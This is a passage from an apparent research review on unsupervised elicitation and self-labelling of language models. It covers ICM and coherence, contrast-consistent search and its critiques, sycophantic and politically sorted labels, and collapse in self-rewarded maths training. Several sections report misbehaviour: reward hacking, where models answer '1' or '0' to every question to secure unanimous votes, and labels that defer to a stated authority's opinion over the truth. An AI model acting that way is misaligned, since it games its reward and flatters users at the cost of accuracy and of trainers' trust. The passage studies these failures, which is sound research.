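Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same pattern in tasks about the opinions and preferences of particular groups. Feng also worked on ICM, so this is not an entirely independent check. They randomly altered ICM labels to make them less coherent while keeping their accuracy within half a percentage point. On two opinion surveys, the coherent labels produced accuracy about eight points higher than the altered ones. On one of the surveys, GlobalOpinionQA, which covers opinions in different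 countries, using the less coherent labels as examples was no better than using no examples. Using the coherent labels gave 71.7 percent accuracy, about the same as the 71.2 percent from using the true survey answers. The advantage was smaller in tests of conversational style and political writing.

One possible explanation for these results is that a model learns more easily from labels whose mistakes are consistent. Imagine two sets of 100 labels, each with 20 mistakes. In the random set, the mistakes follow no rule, so they obscure the rule behind the 80 correct labels. In the ICM set, the model's own concept accounts for nearly all 100 labels, so the examples convey that concept clearly. If that concept is close to the intended one, the model will also do well on new questions. The higher test accuracy suggests that it was close enough on these benchmarks.

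But in that case the 20 mistakes in the ICM set are systematic. They occur where the model's concept differs from the intended one, and training on them does nothing to correct the difference. Wen and colleagues suspect that their labels work better because they fit the model's understanding of the task. Average accuracy does not show how many of these mistakes the trained model repeats. Measuring that would require comparing the mistakes in the labels with those the model makes after training.

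Mahbub and colleagues describe one case in which the most coherent labels were clearly not the best. For Nigerian opinions, ICM examples were not significantly better than no examples. The researchers then fixed four labels to the true survey answers and ran the search again around them. They chose one question from each quarter of the data, picking those on which the model's labels were hardest to predict from the rest. Test accuracy rose by more than thirty points, to 70 percent, while the coherence score fell. Using true answers to four randomly chosen questions gave only 42 percent. Mahbub and colleagues think the original labels were poor because Nigerian views are rare in the pretraining text.

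### Coherence as a preference for short descriptions

A mathematical argument for coherence comes from Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They consider complete sets of answers, one per question, and define the coherence of a set π as

χ(π) = Σ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

This is the log probability that the model gives to the whole set of labels. Mutual predictability is a closely related measure, but the model predicts each label from all the others instead of only those before it.

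Qiu and colleagues illustrate the idea with sauces. Suppose 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70 percent never use it. Of that 70 percent, half put mustard on their burgers and half use something else. Within each of these two groups, half dip their fries in ketchup and half in something else. Ketchup is then more popular than mayonnaise on fries, at 35 percent to 30, and mustard has the same lead on burgers. But only 17.5 percent of people combine mustard with ketchup, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, even though neither answer is the most popular alone.

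Coherence also measures simplicity. The best code based on the model's probabilities takes about −χ(π) bits to write down a set of answers. Answers that follow a rule the model knows need few bits, because the rule predicts most of them, while a list of exceptions needs many. Choosing coherent answers is therefore a form of regularisation, a penalty on complexity that keeps a learner from fitting chance patterns in its data.

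Qiu and colleagues prove a limit on how misleading a simple set of answers can be. Suppose someone has true labels for N randomly chosen questions. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every set π satisfies

|accuracy on all questions − accuracy on the N labelled ones| ≤ √((−2χ(π) + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

For example, with 10,000 true labels and δ = 0.05, the two accuracies differ by at most 10 percentage points for a set that takes 100 bits to describe, and by at most 32 points for one that takes 1,000. With only 100 true labels, the limit for the 100-bit set is above 100 points, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

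ICM uses no true labels for its task. Qiu and colleagues argue that the supervision comes from pretraining, which the model's probabilities already reflect. They conjecture that, under suitable conditions, maximising coherence with a pretrained model has the same effect as fitting true labels while penalising complexity. They give a heuristic argument but no proof.

Their main theorem concerns which model should measure description length. It gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and the bound is highest when the model's probabilities are closest to those of the process that generates the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available. They acknowledge that raising a lower bound does not make a method the best in practice, and that they have not compared coherence with other kinds of regularisation.

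The argument depends on how well the pretrained model approximates the truth. When asked whether coherence would lead to conspiracy theories, Qiu and colleagues reply that most coherent falsehoods contradict the pretraining data and so score poorly. This is a good answer for fringe beliefs, but not for popular misconceptions, which fit the data. The theorem still holds for these misconceptions, but its guarantee weakens as the model's probabilities move away from the true ones.

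Qiu and colleagues also used coherence to detect falsehoods that a judge missed. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to advanced mathematics problems and others that were deliberately wrong but convincing. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it rated them one at a time. The researchers then used the same model to measure how much solutions to about five related problems raised one another's probability, and the honest solutions did so more. A false solution can look plausible alone and still fit badly with others on the same topic. But GPT-5 invented these falsehoods on request, and errors that all follow from one mistaken belief might fit together much better.

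In another experiment, a small Llama model repeatedly answered 100 GSM8K questions, using its answers to some questions as examples for the others. Over 100 runs, accuracy started at an average of 24.9 percent, peaked at 45.9 percent about halfway through and ended at 35.6 percent. Accuracy on held-out questions also rose, from roughly 30 to 40 percent. Coherence helped, but finding the peak requires some way to measure accuracy.

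### How far simpler methods get

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, question whether ICM's search for coherence contributes much to its results. They tried simpler methods on the same datasets and measured how much of the gap between an untrained model and one with golden labels each method closed. For instance, if the untrained model scores 50 percent and the one with golden labels scores 70, a method that reaches 65 has closed three quarters of the gap.

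Putting examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap. Random labels carry no information about the right answers, but the examples still show the model what kind of task it faces and how to reply. On Alpaca, one example with a random label scored within one point of golden examples.

A method called consistent bootstrapping closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap with prompts, and 91 to 99 percent with fine-tuning. The model first labels some examples zero-shot. Eight of these labelled examples go into the prompt for the next batch, and labels from that batch go into a longer prompt. After each round, the method removes contradictions. For each GSM8K problem, for example, it finds the solution the model most confidently judges correct and marks any solution with a different final answer as wrong. The method never computes mutual predictability. It is also much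 faster than ICM, which took hours to label 256 examples on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Part of the original gap may have come from formatting. The prompts in Wen and colleagues' code ended with a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space raised accuracy. In the author-gender test, Shrivastava and colleagues measured accuracy of about 75 percent for the untrained model and 78 percent with golden labels, so ICM had only about three points to gain.

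This evidence weakens the claim that ICM's explicit search for coherence explains the results, but it doesn't prove that coherence is irrelevant. Bootstrapping chooses each new label in light of earlier ones, so it may raise mutual predictability without measuring it. In a comment under Wen and colleagues' announcement, a researcher who supervised follow-up work said they were "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, who had been replicating the project, thought that logical consistency and cue words such as "truthfulness" in the task description mattered much more.

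The success of random examples is also hard to reconcile with the finding that coherent labels beat equally accurate random ones. If random labels work almost as well as golden ones on Alpaca, the pattern of mistakes should matter little there. The conflict might be explained by differences in prompt format or in the number of examples, which was up to 160 in Wen and colleagues' prompts but only one or two in the random-label test. Mahbub and colleagues' results suggest that coherence matters more when the examples must convey something specific, such as the opinions of one country.

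When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on true labels gained roughly ten points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing and some collapsed. They did not test ICM at that size. They suggest that larger training runs teach the model something new, whereas self-made labels can only bring out what it has already learned.

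They conclude that closing the gap on these datasets is "not a very high bar". The datasets contain roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, every example has an objective answer, and no feature is more salient than the truth. Under those conditions the most coherent labels and the most accurate ones are nearly the same, so good results cannot show which of the two a method finds. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan et al., 2026), which summarizes the follow-up study, reports that no technique performed reliably under more realistic conditions.

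## The case that consistency rewards any coherent answer

Sceptics of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) worry about tasks where the most coherent labels are not the most accurate. On these tasks, they argue, ICM will choose the labels that are easiest to predict from one another, even if those labels reflect flattery, political leaning or the opinion of a character in the prompt.

### What the score leaves out

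ICM's score, U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D), combines mutual predictability with a penalty for contradictions. Neither term compares a label with a fact or with anything a person wants. The intended concept affects the score only through the task description in the prompt and what the model learned in pretraining, both of which act by changing the probabilities the model gives the labels.

Suppose a model has to label 100 comparisons between two replies. In each comparison the user has stated an opinion, and exactly one reply agrees with it. One possible set of labels picks the more helpful reply, as the task description asks, and the model predicts each of these labels from the other 99 with a probability of 0.8. Another set picks the reply that agrees with the user, and the model predicts each of those labels with a probability of 0.9. The mutual predictability of each set is then:

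- More helpful: 100 × ln 0.8 ≈ −22.3
- Agrees with the user: 100 × ln 0.9 ≈ −10.5

Neither set of labels contradicts itself, since swapping the order of two replies doesn't change which one is more helpful or which one agrees with the user. I(D) is therefore zero for both sets. With α = 50, the helpfulness labels score about −1,116, and the flattering labels score much higher, at about −527.

If the more helpful reply agrees with the user in 60 of the 100 comparisons, 40 of the flattering labels are wrong, but they would win by the same margin with 5 or 95 wrong if the probabilities stayed the same. These probabilities are invented, though there is some reason to expect flattering labels to be easier to predict than helpful ones. Agreement is visible on the surface of a reply, while judging helpfulness requires working out whether the reply is accurate, complete and suited to the user. A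 clear task description might make the helpful labels easier to predict, so only experiments can show whether the flattering labels score higher in practice.

Mutual predictability also barely penalizes a belief for being uncommon. Suppose 95 percent of the writers in the pretraining text answer a set of 100 questions from one worldview, the other 5 percent answer from an opposing one, and no writer mixes the two. Without any labels, the model gives the minority's answer to a question a probability of 0.05. But ICM predicts each label from all the others, and given 99 minority answers, the model gives the minority's answer to the last question a probability near 1. Both sets of answers therefore score close to zero, the highest possible value.

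The coherence measure of Qiu and colleagues does only slightly better, because it predicts each answer from the ones before it. The first minority answer adds log₂(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits, compared with 0.07 bits for the majority's. The other 99 add almost nothing, so the gap stays at a little over 4 bits however many questions there are. This weakens their reply about conspiracy theories, that most coherent falsehoods contradict the pretraining data and so score poorly. The reply works for a falsehood that nobody has defended at length, but less well for a belief system that a small group of writers has set out consistently. The gap would probably be larger in practice, because real groups are less uniform than this one and real models follow the examples in a prompt less closely than assumed here.

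Qiu and colleagues leave open whether knowledge from pretraining is enough to determine a single best set of answers. They note that ideologies now seen as wrong, such as the moral defence of slavery, have almost always proved inconsistent with new observations. ICM uses a fixed model to label a fixed set of examples, so it receives no new observations.

### Contrast-consistent search

The dispute began with an earlier method. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, reasoned that a model trained to imitate people may repeat a misconception even if it represents the truth internally. They tried to read that truth from the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no true labels and works as follows:

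1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Call these texts x⁺ and x⁻.
2. Record the model's activations for each text. Subtract the average over all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the final word alone no longer separates the two groups.
3. Train a probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability p that the text is true.

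Training the probe means minimising the sum of two losses over all the questions:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so a confidence loss is added that is low only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero. As with any label-free method, the losses don't determine which side is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever direction gave the higher accuracy.

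On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers. A probe trained on true labels reached 83.7 percent. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS accuracy on that model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This suggested that CCS had found something closer to the knowledge stored in the model than to its written answers. Burns and colleagues argued that CCS worked because truth satisfies its consistency conditions and few other features in a language model were likely to do so.

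### Why arbitrary features satisfy the conditions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies them. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for example according to whether the question has an even number of letters. Their first theorem states that some probe achieves the best possible CCS loss and answers every question according to h. The proof sets p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, and substitutes these into the losses:

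L_consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

L_confidence = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The confidence loss is zero because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The loss cannot be lower than zero, so this probe achieves the same loss as one that answers every question truthfully. With n questions there are 2ⁿ such rules, and all have the same CCS loss.

A second theorem covers real probes, which give probabilities between 0 and 1. Replacing each probability p with 1 − p for any group of questions leaves the consistency loss unchanged. For example, if the probe gave 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", it now gives 0.1 and 0.8. The sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is still 0.1 away from 1, so the loss stays at 0.01. The confidence loss also stays the same after a correction by Farquhar and colleagues that makes it treat probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. Choosing which questions to reverse can therefore turn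 any probe into a classifier for any rule without changing its loss.

The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that training will produce them. A weighted sum of activations cannot express most arbitrary rules, and training tends to find the most prominent of those it can express. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the most prominent feature could be knowledge. They object that the consistency conditions do not make this likely, so the original explanation for the method's success fails even where the method works.

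### Probes that learned a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice, using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They compared CCS with two simpler methods that also use no labels, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means. PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most, and k-means sorts the activations into two clusters.

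The researchers first added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each review. PCA, k-means and CCS had all classified the original reviews accurately, but with the extra word their accuracy fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

A more realistic version introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Each prompt stated that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random, and then asked what the model thought. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's actual sentiment poorly. A probe trained on true labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations contained the right answer even though the unsupervised methods missed it. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL,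 a model trained to follow instructions, where the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to produce it.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may not represent Alice's beliefs. A probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the text. Such a probe would still fail to classify the review, but it would be weaker evidence that a probe can pick up a character's beliefs instead of the model's knowledge.

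Another experiment is harder to explain by word matching, because Alice never gives an opinion on the text in question. The model had to choose the topic of a short text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice, an anti-capitalist, giving a wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but stayed accurate on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so whether a probe learned the correct topic or Alice's answer depended on chance. PCA and k-means stayed accurate on companies.

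The experimenters planted all these distractions, and a real dataset is unlikely to contain anything as blatant as "Banana", but ordinary wording also affected the results. On TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, the methods did better with Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid myths. A method that detected what the model knows should not need that instruction. CCS and PCA also gave the same answers more often than their separate accuracies would predict, even though PCA does not use consistency. The consistency conditions therefore seem to have contributed little to CCS's results.

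Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency conditions to rule out random words but not other people's beliefs. A model trained to predict internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures, famous people and believers in various superstitions would say. Each of these sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Burns had suggested that there would be few such sets, so researchers could check each one to find the model's knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues think there are probably many.

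### Mutual predictability as a reply

Wen and colleagues accept this criticism of CCS and say that mutual predictability solves the problem. This is a strong reply to the theorem. None of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to choose the winners of 100 unrelated comparisons breaks a logical rule, but nearly all of them follow no pattern, so a model can do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5. Such labels have a mutual predictability of 100 × ln 0.5, or about −69.3, far below the −22.3 of the helpful labels in the earlier example. Adding mutual predictability to the score therefore excludes almost all the features that the theorem allows.

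Rewarding consistency does not exclude the features that misled the probes. Labels that follow Alice's stated opinion are extremely predictable, because a model that has seen a few examples only has to copy a word. Labels that depend on whether a text ends in "Banana" are also extremely predictable.

Shrivastava and colleagues built a probe around mutual predictability, and on a few datasets it was about as accurate as CCS. They attribute the similarity to both methods searching for a wide gap between two groups of activations. ICM, which uses the model's predicted labels instead of its activations, was clearly more accurate than CCS. Still, the probe result suggests that mutual predictability is closer to the older consistency conditions than Wen and colleagues' reply implies.

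Wen and colleagues' poem test, in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, counts against the simplest form of the sceptics' argument. "Prefer the poem that mentions the sun" is easy to learn from examples, so a full set of labels following that rule would probably score very high. ICM did not find that set, even with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its search adds whichever label the model assigns the highest probability, which keeps it close to the model's existing interpretation of the task description. A coherent rule therefore needs more than a high score to win, because it must also be salient enough to the model for the search to reach it. Flattery or political leaning is much more likely to meet that condition than a private taste for poems about the sun.

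Which answers a model scores as coherent may also depend on its training. Qiu and colleagues used Qwen3 models of different sizes to measure the coherence of eight chatbots' answers to open-ended research questions. They then checked how well coherence tracked each chatbot's rating on LMArena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two answers. Using a larger Qwen3 model improved the match most for base models and least for chat assistants trained on human feedback. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that preference training moves coherence away from accuracy. The evidence is thin, because the test covered only eight chatbots and the ratings reflect what voters like, which may include flattery. Still, it is a reason to label with a base model, as ICM normally does.

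### Tests with a competing feature

Canavan and colleagues tested whether a model labels by the concept in the prompt or by something more salient. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and three datasets, each containing a feature that competed with the one specified in the prompt.

The model was given one correct and one incorrect solution to each GSM8K mathematics problem and asked which was more correct. In the sycophancy version, the prompt added that the user was not sure but a professor had given a certain answer, which was taken at random from one of the two solutions. In the other two versions, the researchers picked a solution at random and either changed its punctuation, for instance by replacing full stops with exclamation marks, or rewrote it in the past or future tense. None of these features indicated which solution was correct.

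The other two datasets already had competing features. LIAR contains statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, labeled for factual correctness and political stance, which are uncorrelated. Civil Comments contains comments from a news site, labeled for features such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. For these datasets, Canavan and colleagues changed the prompt to ask about one feature or the other.

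| Dataset | What the prompt asked about | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Which solution is more correct | A professor's answer | Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy |
| GSM8K | Which solution is more correct | Unusual punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| GSM8K | Which solution is more correct | Past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| LIAR | Factual correctness | Political leaning | All but one kind of method followed political leaning more closely |
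| Civil Comments | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity | All but one method followed toxicity about as closely, or more closely |

The professor's answer had a limited effect. A method that always agreed with the professor would have been right half the time. Most methods did better than that, so they must still have given some weight to the mathematics. Some deference is reasonable, since professors are usually right about school mathematics. It did harm here because the researchers had made the professor's answer random, which no method could learn without true labels.

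Canavan and colleagues suggest that sycophancy did the most damage because it was the most salient of the three features. This is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately, so the explanation partly restates the result.

The LIAR results are more worrying because the failure was more complete and the researchers had not planted the competing feature. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was politically left-wing, every method mostly sorted the statements by political leaning, as it should. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of many PCA probes still followed leaning more closely than facts. The methods that failed included ordinary prompting, CCS, PCA and bootstrapping, in which the model's earlier labels serve as examples for later ones.

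The model may have sorted the statements by politics partly because a small model can recognise a left-wing statement more easily than it can check one. Not knowing the facts would explain low accuracy, but it doesn't justify the political sorting. Using these labels to train a model for truthfulness would teach it to favour one political side.

On Civil Comments, when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, only bootstrapping produced labels that tracked it more closely than toxicity. The PCA ensembles that had worked on LIAR failed here. Canavan and colleagues stress in a summary that these failures occurred even though the prompt clearly stated the desired concept, so a clear task description is not enough to make a model label by that concept.

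### How far the tests apply to ICM

Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it needs much less compute and is about as accurate. They also did not test fine-tuning the model on its own labels, which is how a developer would normally use them. Fine-tuning could strengthen or weaken the competing feature, and these experiments do not show which.

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to run ICM with the original code and settings but had trouble reproducing the published results. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the task of guessing an author's gender, accuracy reached about 65 percent, then gradually fell to 60. Other researchers told them of similar problems. The declines fit the sceptics' prediction that a search for coherence can replace accurate labels with more predictable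 ones, but an undetected fault in the code or the prompts could also have caused them.

Qiu and colleagues had a related problem with their own method, in which a small model repeatedly revises its answers to mathematics questions. In early runs the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow range, and the researchers suspect that these answers were highly coherent but often wrong. They made the process more stable by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original prompt instead of its latest answers. They also warn that if the model used to measure coherence differs even slightly from what people want, strong optimisation could move the results arbitrarily far from their wishes.

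After the 2026 tests, the optimists' reply therefore still holds against the theorem, but not against the problem of salient features. Political leaning and a professor's answer are both predictable, so mutual predictability gives no reason to expect ICM to ignore them. The closest evidence comes from bootstrapping, which followed the wrong feature on LIAR and the right one on Civil Comments. A direct test would run ICM on LIAR with a prompt about factual correctness, then compare the scores of the factual labels, the political labels and the labels ICM chose. If the political labels scored higher than the factual ones, the problem would be the score itself. If ICM chose political labels even though the factual ones scored higher, the problem would be the search, and a better search could fix it.

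## Whether wrong labels cancel out or add up

Mathematics is a cleaner test of self-labelling than politics or flattery, because researchers can check every label against a reference answer. In the usual experiment, the model answers each question several times, its most common answer becomes the label, and reinforcement learning rewards every response that ends in that answer. Many of these labels are wrong, and researchers disagree about their effect. On a single question with a wrong label, training should make the model surer of its mistake. Wilson and colleagues argue that unrelated mistakes largely cancel out across a whole batch of questions.

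### How voting hardens a single wrong answer

Suppose a model gives only two answers to a question, the wrong one with probability 0.6 and the correct one with probability 0.4. In a vote among 9 samples, the wrong answer wins 73 percent of the time. More samples make this worse. With 65, the wrong answer wins about 95 percent of the time. Training on the vote then raises the probability of the wrong answer, so the next vote is even more likely to be wrong.

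He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove where this process leads. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for changing the model too much in one round. If each round of training reached its optimum, the new probability would be

p_new = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p / (1 − p), by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, the odds of a wrong majority answer that starts at 1.5 grow to 3, 6, 12 and then 24, and its probability rises from 0.60 to 0.75, 0.86, 0.92 and 0.96. A correct answer that started at 0.60 would rise in the same way.

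A real training step covers only part of the distance to p_new. The theorem assumes that each step covers at least some fixed fraction of it, and that the majority answer never changes. Under these assumptions, p converges to 1, and the gap between p and 1 eventually shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. The final model always gives the answer that was most frequent at the start. He et al. call this sharpening, because training strengthens a preference that the model already had, whether right or wrong. They extend the analysis to rewards for confidence.

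The penalty in the theorem applies to changes since the previous round. Developers more often penalise drift from the original model, which would cap the odds at e^(1/β) times their starting value. But if the penalty is weak, the cap is too high to matter. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) set β to 0.001, which would let the odds grow by a factor of up to e^1000.

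When He and colleagues trained a model on one problem at a time, the results matched the theorem closely. On four problems, the most frequent answer started with 7 to 15 percent of 1,024 samples, which was enough to win the vote. After 50 steps it had at least 98.5 percent, and the winning answer had never changed. They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases, the model kept the answer it already favoured and became more confident in it. It switched from a wrong answer to the right one in two cases, and from right to wrong in one.

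### Early gains and later decline

On larger sets of questions, self-made rewards usually work well at first. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a base model from Alibaba, on the questions of the MATH dataset with several kinds of reward. Two of these reward confidence instead of agreement between answers. Self-certainty is high when the probabilities the model gives to possible next words are far from equal. The entropy reward is high when the model concentrates its probability on few words. The table gives the percentage of test questions the model answered correctly.

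| Reward | MATH-500 (competition problems) | GSM8K (school problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.4 | 27.8 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 87.3 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 |
| Self-certainty | 80.2 | 80.7 |
| Low entropy | 80.2 | 87.2 |

Some of this improvement probably came from learning to present answers properly rather than from better mathematics, and that doesn't require correct labels. A model that solves 72 percent of competition problems should solve more than 28 percent of school problems, so the checking program probably could not read some of its early answers to the school problems. In a similar experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the share of responses with a readable answer rose from 67 to 84 percent in the first eight steps.

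The gains often disappear with longer training. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes. On MATH and on past questions from AIME, an American school competition, this worked as well as training on the true answers. But on MATH, accuracy collapsed when training on votes went beyond two passes through the questions. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy at first rose as quickly as it did with true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on the true answers kept improving the model.

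He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five different rewards on a smaller Qwen model. They varied the batch size, the number of samples, the randomness of sampling and the penalty for drift, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable combination lasted only about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, because every extra word lowers that probability. The entropy rewards led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict. Accuracy fell more gradually with majority voting and self-certainty.

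In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and puzzles about graphs. Under prolonged training on majority votes, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pretraining, kept its gains. Rewarding self-certainty instead eventually failed with every model. The starting model matters, since a Llama model also improved by training on its own votes after Rahman and colleagues gave it more mathematical pretraining and then examples of worked reasoning.

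Training can also be more stable with fewer questions. In tests by He and colleagues, training on 32 or 128 questions remained stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the model soon gives the same answer every time it sees a question. All its responses to that question then earn the same reward, which leaves no basis for favoring one over another, so training effectively stops. The model may therefore keep many wrong answers even when training is stable.

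He and colleagues tested an extreme case by training a model on 32 questions for which its most frequent answer was wrong and made up more than 40 percent of its samples. One or two votes were correct at a few early steps. After 100 steps none were, and the model's answers to each question were becoming unanimous. Its scores on two other sets of competition problems, AIME24 and AMC23, still went up, even though its mistakes on the 32 questions had become entrenched.

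He and colleagues think that such a small set changes the model only locally. This could explain why the mistakes did not spread, but not why the other scores improved. Better formatting may account for part of the gain. Wilson and colleagues point out that Qwen models are also known to improve with rewards unrelated to correctness. The run is good evidence that a model can entrench some mistakes without getting worse elsewhere, but much weaker evidence that a model can learn mathematics from wrong labels.

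### When the model answers "1" to everything

Accuracy can collapse because a model learns to exploit the reward, which is easily mistaken for confirmation bias. After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained responded to every question with incoherent text and the final answer 1. Always giving the same answer guarantees a unanimous vote and therefore the highest possible reward. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit the reward in the same way by always answering 0.

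An example from Rahman and colleagues shows that such an answer may have little to do with what the model can work out. A Qwen model had to calculate how much sucrose was needed for a solution of a given concentration. Its reasoning reached the correct amount, 68.4 grams, but it gave 0 as its final answer. Every other sample also ended in 0, so the response received the full reward. The model had learned which final answer earned the reward, and there is no sign that it had come to treat 0 as the right amount.

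Answering 1 to every question is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task. An entrenched mistake, by contrast, is a wrong answer to a specific question that the model tended to give before training and gives more often afterwards. The wrong answers to the 32 selected questions fit this description.

The two problems also need different remedies. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every question, then trained against those stored answers. Accuracy was about as good as with fresh votes, and training was more stable. Always answering 1 no longer works with stored labels, because the model cannot change them by changing its answers. But this method does not correct the original model's mistakes, which all remain in the stored labels.

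Rahman and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of real mistakes. For a random share of 2,048 training questions, they replaced the true answer with the model's most frequent wrong answer. These labels were also fixed, so the model could not manipulate them. With up to 30 percent of the answers replaced, most models did almost as well on test questions as with clean labels. Qwen models tolerated up to 70 percent in mathematics and science. Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, got worse at 50 percent or more. In mathematics, Llama learned the wrong answers almost as readily as the correct ones. The sharpening theorem covers one question at a time, so it cannot explain why many wrong labels did little harm to other questions.

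### Why a wrong label barely affects its own question

Wilson and colleagues start from the way reinforcement learning updates a model. For each question in a batch, the algorithm calculates a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's weights would make the rewarded responses more likely. It then adds up the gradients of all B questions and changes the weights once:

G = g_1 + g_2 + … + g_B

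A model uses the same weights to answer every question, so each question's gradient affects the answers to all of them. Wilson and colleagues measured how much of the change in a question's answers comes from its own gradient. The share was between 0.09 and 0.38 percent for two Qwen3 models with batches of 64 to 128 questions, and 0.83 percent for a Llama model with batches of 64. More than 99 percent of the change therefore came from other questions.

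A wrong label therefore has little effect on how the model answers its own question. In one batch, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of them, according to a linear estimate. By contrast, when He and colleagues checked their theorem on single problems, the problem's own gradient was the entire update, so there were no gradients from other problems to outweigh a wrong label.

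Whether wrong labels do harm then depends on how their effects add up. Proposition 1 gives the length of a sum of vectors. Let s be their typical length (the root mean square), and let ρ be their average alignment, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Then

‖v_1 + … + v_B‖² = B · s² · (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

A hundred unrelated vectors of length 1 mostly cancel, so their sum has a length of about 10, while a hundred identical ones have a sum of length 100. If the vectors align even slightly on average, the sum's length eventually grows in proportion to the number of vectors instead of its square root.

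Proposition 2 applies this to wrong votes. Take the update from majority votes and split it into a part along the true-label update and a part at right angles to it. The misdirection R is the length of the part at right angles, divided by the length of the true-label update. If votes are wrong on a share ε of the questions, then

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

Here s_e and ρ_e are the typical length and alignment of the errors, where an error is the part at right angles that a wrong vote contributes. The values s_g and ρ_g are the same measures for the true-label gradients. If the errors are unrelated, ρ_e is 0 and the last fraction shrinks as the batch grows, so the misdirection disappears at any error rate. If the errors are aligned, the fraction's numerator and denominator grow together. R then approaches ε · (s_e / s_g) · √(ρ_e / ρ_g), and larger batches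 cannot reduce it further.

The table gives R for an invented case in which a fifth of the votes are wrong, errors and true-label gradients have the same typical length, and ρ_g is 0.02.

| Questions per batch | R with unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | R with aligned errors (ρ_e = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.45 |

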